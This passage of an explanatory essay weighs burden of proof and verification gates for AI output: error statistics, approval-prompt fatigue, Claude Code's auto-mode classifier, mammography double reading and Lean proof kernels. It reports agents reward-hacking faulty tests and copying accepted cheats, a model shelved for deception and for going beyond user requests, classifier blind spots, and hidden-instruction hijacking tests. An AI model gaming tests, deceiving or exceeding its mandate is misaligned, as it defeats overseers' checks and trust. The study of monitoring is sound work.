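A default also determines who must produce evidence and who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. In the United States, a company must show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it, whereas the government generally must show that a dietary supplement is unsafe before removing it from sale. If nobody has studied a substance properly, it stays off the market as a medicine but may stay on sale as a supplement.

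A leaked bill from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, would treat AI models more like supplements. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the US government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency could suspend a model.

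According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the court would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators who examine models. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. In the terms of the three-option rule, the court would have to consider G when deciding on the order, while L would matter mainly as a threshold the government had to prove.

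The burden of proof can matter a lot when the possible loss is much bigger than the gain. If blocking a model costs society $1 billion and the catastrophe it might cause would cost $100 billion, blocking it is worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 1%. If the government had to show that a catastrophe was more likely than not, it could block the model only when that chance was above 50%. The draft's words "foreseeable" and "imminent" don't correspond to either figure, so a court would have to decide how likely a catastrophe must be. A danger that experts put at 10% would be hard to prove in court, even though it is ten times the chance that would justify blocking the model.

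Another argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has the model, the test results and the people who built it. An outside body that must prove a danger may first need information that only the developer has. But a power to block models can be abused. Hashim, although very critical of the draft, describes it as the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" has targeted. A court that owes the government no deference is itself a distrust structure, directed at the government. Critics of the draft worry more about developers, but a law could reasonably guard against both developers and the government. For example, it could require a developer to show that a model is safe before release, and let the developer appeal quickly to a court if the government refuses unreasonably.

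Stanciuc reports that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite the part of the draft that overrides state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, as saying that the text did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Neither response commits Anthropic to moving the burden of proof.

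The EU has been arguing about a similar reversal in Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it would turn the article from a right not to face automated decisions into a list of when such decisions are allowed. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) calls this a shift from a prohibition with limited exceptions to a permission with conditions.

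If the exceptions and conditions were identical, the two versions could differ only in doubtful cases, where a prohibition requires the company to show that an exception applies. The proposal would also allow more decisions by loosening what counts as necessary for a contract. A lender could treat an automated decision as necessary even if an employee could have made the same decision.

The EU's data protection bodies want to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*. Member states seem to have moved in that direction. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22's structure. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of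 GDPR* reports that a later version restated the right not to be subject to automated processing except under specific conditions. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing Article 22 therefore still applies.

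### How to open a zone

An organisation that refuses AI output because of errors needs to decide how much evidence would be enough to start accepting it. If a system's error rate is e, the chance that n independent outputs are all correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. For small error rates, this chance falls to 5% when n × e is about 3. After n independent outputs without an error, the organisation can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n.

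In the customer records example, the company can stop checking scripts when fewer than 0.5% are wrong. Its checks catch only 80% of errors, so an error rate of 0.5% would look like 0.4%. The company therefore needs about 3/0.004 = 750 checked scripts with no errors found. A weaker check would not change that number. If the checks caught only half the errors, the company could stop checking at a higher error rate, 0.8%, which would also look like 0.4%.

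Moving from refusal to checking takes much less evidence, because up to 7.3% of the scripts can be wrong before checking stops being worthwhile. About 40 clean cases would be enough. The company can collect them without risk by having an expert thoroughly review scripts that the assistant writes but nobody runs. It could then allow checked use, and the checks would supply the cases needed for the next decision.

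Requiring 95% confidence puts the burden of proof on the system. Someone who began by thinking every possible error rate equally likely would estimate the rate at 1/(n + 2) after n cases with no errors, if the checks catch every error. That estimate reaches 0.5% after 198 cases, about a third of the 600 needed for 95% confidence. The extra cases, roughly 400, guard against a lucky run, and an organisation might reasonably ask for fewer when errors are easy to fix.

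The test can also reject a good system. An assistant that gets only 0.1% of its scripts wrong has a fifth of the permitted error rate, but the company still has a 45% chance of finding at least one error in 750 checked scripts. To allow for this, it could permit one error in a longer test of about 1,190 scripts. It should set the length and the permitted number of errors beforehand. If it instead restarts the count after every error, an assistant that gets 1% of scripts wrong, twice the limit, will eventually produce a clean run of 750 by luck, after about 50,000 scripts on average, or seven weeks at 1,000 a day.

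The cases also have to resemble the ones the system will face later. Six hundred correct changes of address are weak evidence that it will handle refunds correctly, and 600 scripts based on the same 20 templates may provide little more evidence than 20 cases. If an attacker can choose the input, a long clean record may not mean much, because the attacker will look for cases the test left out.

When AI output is refused by default for reasons other than errors, lifting the refusal requires different evidence. The Washington Times (2025) describes a bill to bar federal agencies from using AI systems shaped by foreign adversaries, with exceptions for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. A company could get its system off the list by showing that it had freed itself from the adversary's influence, which thousands of correct answers would not show. Similarly, an open-source project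 worried about copyright would need to know what a tool was trained on, and a company worried about a mistake it could not undo might be satisfied with a reliable backup.

After opening a zone, an organisation should keep checking a small random sample, because otherwise it will stop finding out about errors. Suppose the assistant's error rate jumps to 5%, and the company checks 20 scripts a day and catches 80% of the wrong ones in that sample. It has a 56% chance of finding an error on the first day and a 91% chance within three days. Once it finds one, it can bring back full checking while it investigates.

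A change to the model can cause such a jump. It can also make the earlier count invalid, because the 750 clean cases came from a different system. The company could ask the supplier to keep the old version available, or test the new version on old scripts whose correct form the company already knows. If it can do neither, it has to start counting again. A company that runs 300 scripts a month on a model that changes every month will never collect 750 cases from one version, so it should keep checking.

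## Do verification gates catch errors?

The rule for accepting, checking or refusing output requires a catch rate, the share of errors that checking finds, but an organisation can often only guess it. The rate depends a great deal on who or what does the checking. It also depends on independence, meaning how little the checker has in common with whatever produced the output, because a reviewer who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to notice it.

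| Who checks | Example | Main cost | What the checker may share with the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same user | She approves each command before it runs | Interruptions | Her own assumptions about the task |
| A second person | A colleague approves each deletion | Skilled time | The same evidence, and sometimes the first person's verdict |
| Another AI system | A classifier blocks risky commands | Computing, and good commands blocked by mistake | Similar training, or even the same model |
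| A proof checker | A program tests every step of a proof | Writing the proof in a formal language | Very little, apart from the statement to be proved |

### Approval prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for approval before it ran most commands or changed a file. The user was the only gate, or what Laux would call a first-degree overseer. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reported that users accepted 93% of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. A quarter of interactive sessions began without prompts because the permission checks were switched off.

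Like an acceptance rate, a high approval rate isn't enough by itself to tell whether users review commands carefully. If ten in 1,000 commands are dangerous, a careful user who rejects those ten and 20 harmless ones approves 97%, the same rate as a user who rejects 30 at random without reading any.

To tell these users apart, someone has to plant errors and count how many get through. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

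Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after a tester had answered 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

It is unclear whether people would do better in their own work. The testers were in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and a programmer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But she would not have an evaluator watching her, and a real dangerous command might be less obvious than the planted ones.

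The same company's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Asking people fewer and larger questions seems promising, because plans appear much less often than permission prompts and users are well placed to judge whether a plan matches what they want done. But the rejection rate for plans, like the approval rate for prompts, doesn't measure how well users catch errors. Users reject many plans simply because they prefer another approach, and nobody has planted dangerous plans to see how many users stop. An approved plan may also leave out the command that does the damage.

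At a catch rate of 13.6%, the two-minute check on the customer records scripts is not worth running, because the rate would have to be about 20%. Checking would be better than refusing the scripts only if more than 98.2% of them were correct, and better than accepting them unchecked only if fewer than 97.1% were. Both can't be true, so the company should either accept the scripts unchecked or refuse them.

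This calculation still assumes that each check takes two minutes, but people who click through prompts take less time. If a prompt takes five seconds, a 13.6% catch rate is worth having when between 97.8% and 99.9% of scripts are correct. However, the gain is at most about 75 seconds of work per script, and a programmer can easily lose more time than that to an interruption.

Requiring more effort at each prompt might raise the catch rate, but the cognitive forcing experiments suggest that it helps only if people spend the effort examining the output. An organisation can estimate its catch rate by planting errors. If it plants 50 and its reviewers catch 40, the true rate is probably between 67% and 89%. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, and reviewers must not recognise them as tests.

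### A second person

The colleague who approves the programmer's deletions has not spent the day clicking through the assistant's prompts, so he may be more alert than she is. Suppose that each of them catches 80% of wrong commands and that either can block one. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they always miss the same commands, they still miss 20%, and his review catches no additional errors.

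Most pairs of reviewers probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that one wrong command in ten would fool anyone, and that each reviewer misses another one in ten for reasons of their own, such as tiredness. Each reviewer still catches 80% of the wrong commands, but together they miss about 11%. A third reviewer would reduce that only to about 10%. The company would do better to give someone different evidence, such as a list of the records that the command would delete.

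More reviewers also reject more good output. If each of two independent reviewers wrongly blocks 5% of correct commands, the pair blocks almost 10%.

The EU's AI Act requires a second person in one situation, which is remote biometric identification (such as picking out a face in a crowd). Under Article 14(5), the organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate verification matters because someone who knows a colleague has confirmed a match may simply agree. The rule has a large exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law can set it aside as disproportionate. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

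As with Detroit's photo line-ups, people who compare the same two faces may make the same mistake even if they work separately. If the faces look very alike, even ten people might not be enough. A travel record showing that the suspect was abroad would be a far more independent check.

Breast screening provides better evidence on what a second person adds. In many programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the strain this puts on staff: radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, while programmes are short of radiologists.

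Two independent readers who each found 80% of cancers would together find 96%. In German screening from 2011 to 2016, double reading detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers, according to figures in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Some of the remaining cancers were presumably invisible at the time or grew afterwards, so more readers would not have caught them.

A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether every mammogram needs two readers. An AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. As *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* explains, one radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also consult the system's assessment when making their decisions. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.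 If about a tenth of mammograms score 10, the new arrangement needs 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction in the trial was 44%.

The first results showed only that the change seemed safe. Among the first 80,033 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that this difference was just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the later analysis of detection, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without it, an increase of 29%.

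To learn how many cancers screening missed, and not only how many it found, the researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI-supported group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

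MASAI is good evidence for using second readers where the risk is highest instead of spreading them evenly. But the trial introduced decision support and changed the allocation of readers at the same time, so how much each contributed to the improvement is unknown. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't support clearing low-risk ones based on the system's assessment alone.

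An AI system can miss the same cancers that people do. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of one product on past mammograms. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the older version gave the top score to 45.0% and the newer one to 44.5%. The update improved recognition only of cancers that radiologists were already finding. A buyer who saw only the first pair of figures would have overestimated what the new version could add.

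Still, 45% is well above the roughly 10% expected by chance, so an AI reader can add something. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. A high enough AI score sent the case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had marked it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this worked better than conventional reading.

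### Another AI system

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier built on a language model takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic describes three levels. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead at once. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later. Everything else goes to the classifier. It first makes a quick decision, with instructions to err towards blocking, then reconsiders more carefully anything it was about to block.

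Adding a second step to the classifier makes it wrongly block fewer actions but miss more that it should block. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the quick first decision alone would have wrongly blocked 8.5%, compared with 0.4% for the two steps together. On 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the second step raised the share the classifier missed from 6.6% to 17%. Because the sample is so small, the true miss rate for the two steps together could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

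In the August test, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. These included 800 that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed. Used together, the two checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the human check would have added almost nothing.

These figures also show that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. This can mislead an organisation that has no planted errors and judges its classifier by the errors its staff find. The classifier blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, so that method would put its catch rate at 96%, when the actual rate was 89%.

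Anthropic made the classifier somewhat independent by limiting its inputs. It receives the user's messages and the actions that Claude proposes, but not Claude's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action. In the company's tests, the classifier performed worse when its inputs included those explanations and the results of earlier actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. A human reviewer who did not know what the user wanted could make the same mistake.

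All of these results come from a company that benefits if people stop reviewing commands. Anthropic sells access to Claude. In the August announcement that reports the test, it also made auto mode the default and told customers that business users who adopted it complete about 25% more code changes. In a companion article for customers, *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too wide for a modest bias to explain, but an outside group should repeat the test with commands that Anthropic did not choose.

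Some of the company's other evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flag. If the systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the auto mode percentage would fall without any improvement in safety.

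Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent. In auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models. If the attempts were independent, the earlier rule of three divided by the number of clean cases would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But they were ten repetitions of 72 scenarios, and if repetitions of a scenario tend to have the same outcome, the limit is closer to 4%. The result is reassuring about the models, but it is little evidence of whether the gate works, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time without auto mode and so left the classifier almost nothing to catch.

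Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to production systems. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks each action by hand when Claude is working on live infrastructure. Auto mode also rejects some actions by default. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so users who want to do that have to run the command themselves or leave auto mode. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

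An AI checker can have an excellent catch rate and still fail to keep bad work from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which AI agents solved programming problems. One of the tests for each problem was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents to report such a problem and forbade them to write code just to satisfy the test. Many agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic gate had marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. On these problems, the gate therefore rejected honest solutions and accepted cheats.

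Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In the first team experiment, 94% of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. A gate's mistake in accepting a cheat can therefore be hard to correct later, because other agents have already learned from it.

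Vaid then replaced the automatic gate with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, even though it used the same model as the workers. Apparently a model can recognise a cheat when reviewing code, even if it might write the same cheat when solving the problem itself. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw one cheated themselves. The reviewer would probably have stopped most of those cheats too, but the company would still have paid for 59 pieces of useless work, and the reviewer would have had many more chances to make a mistake.

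Warnings helped most when they came early. When the record had no verdict on a cheat, a warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of agents who cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid recommends that a system mark code as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but nobody has tested that.

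The choice of model also made a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold elsewhere, since a study that Vaid cites found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Every task in these experiments was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, so the results don't show how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

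AI checkers' task may also get harder, because several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

### Proof checkers

Mathematicians have a gate with a much better catch rate in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Unlike a human reviewer's judgment, the kernel's result isn't affected by fatigue or a confident tone. If the kernel has no bugs, it catches every invalid proof, whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

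The main drawback used to be the labour of writing a proof in such detail. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI has reduced this labour so much that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model can now verify their own papers. Large proofs still need a lot of computing. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to examine it, his computer ran out of memory, and he could check the proof only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

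Kernels sometimes have bugs. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), writes that AI agents have become very effective at finding them, and links to two August 2026 reports on such bugs. Lean's developers responded by including four additional kernels with the software, and users can run a proof through all of them.

One of the four, con-leche, has a proof of its own correctness. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close supervision by the programmer Joachim Breitner. The proof covers the checking method but not the compiler, which turns the kernel's code into something a computer can run. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, which has a different compiler. An invalid proof would now get past both versions only if the two compilers shared a fault, which de Moura considers very unlikely.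 A company could design its human checks the same way, by identifying what its reviewers have in common and changing that first.

An AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, and mathematicians hurried to check it. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that they turned to his new kernel. Some people had worried that AI agents might exploit a bug in a kernel instead of finding a real proof, but Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

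The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. If someone wrote this in Lean using its natural numbers, which include zero, the statement would be false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

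That mistake would come to light, since nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the author accidentally limits n to multiples of 4. The restricted theorem is true, and it follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat knew how to prove. The kernel would accept the proof, and a careless reader might think it proved the whole theorem.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI system, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 results with code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper, for example, announces a proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. The presence of Lean code therefore doesn't guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked.

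OpenAI has withdrawn three of the 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. This is only weak evidence that Lean keeps errors out. About 55% of the papers had no Lean code, so three papers chosen at random would all lack it about 17% of the time.

People therefore still have to check the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof but not always short. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages. In a recent formal version, the definitions needed to understand the theorem's statement take up about 5,600 lines, and Xena's author has not met anyone who claims to have checked all the important ones carefully. The strongest evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, because a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

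Other work could use similar gates if someone can write down exactly what counts as correct. For example, a company might require proof that a script changes only one customer's records. The proof could not show that this customer had asked for the change. Anthropic's classifier makes most of its mistakes on a similar question, whether the user really agreed to an action.

### A release that did not happen

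Developers also use gates to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which a model must pass before the company's own staff can work with it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out checks for later stages, including close monitoring while staff use a model and protections against misuse after public release.

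On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond what a user had asked without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing.

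OpenAI's reviewers were far from independent, because the company had built and tested the model and stood to earn money from it. They stopped it anyway, which is evidence that a company's internal gate can work against its short-term interest. This case doesn't show how often the gate catches faults, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many models with similar faults have passed.

In November, OpenAI began to bring in outside assessors. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) that will evaluate OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring systems. The rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The arrangement should make the checking more independent, although the assessors work on OpenAI's premises and depend on the company for access.

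OpenAI could estimate the assessors' catch rate the way Anthropic tested people's responses to prompts. It could train faults into some models on purpose, mix them with sound ones, and count how many of the faulty ones the assessors stop. This would be expensive, and a small test would be imprecise. If the assessors stopped 16 of 20 faulty models, their true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.
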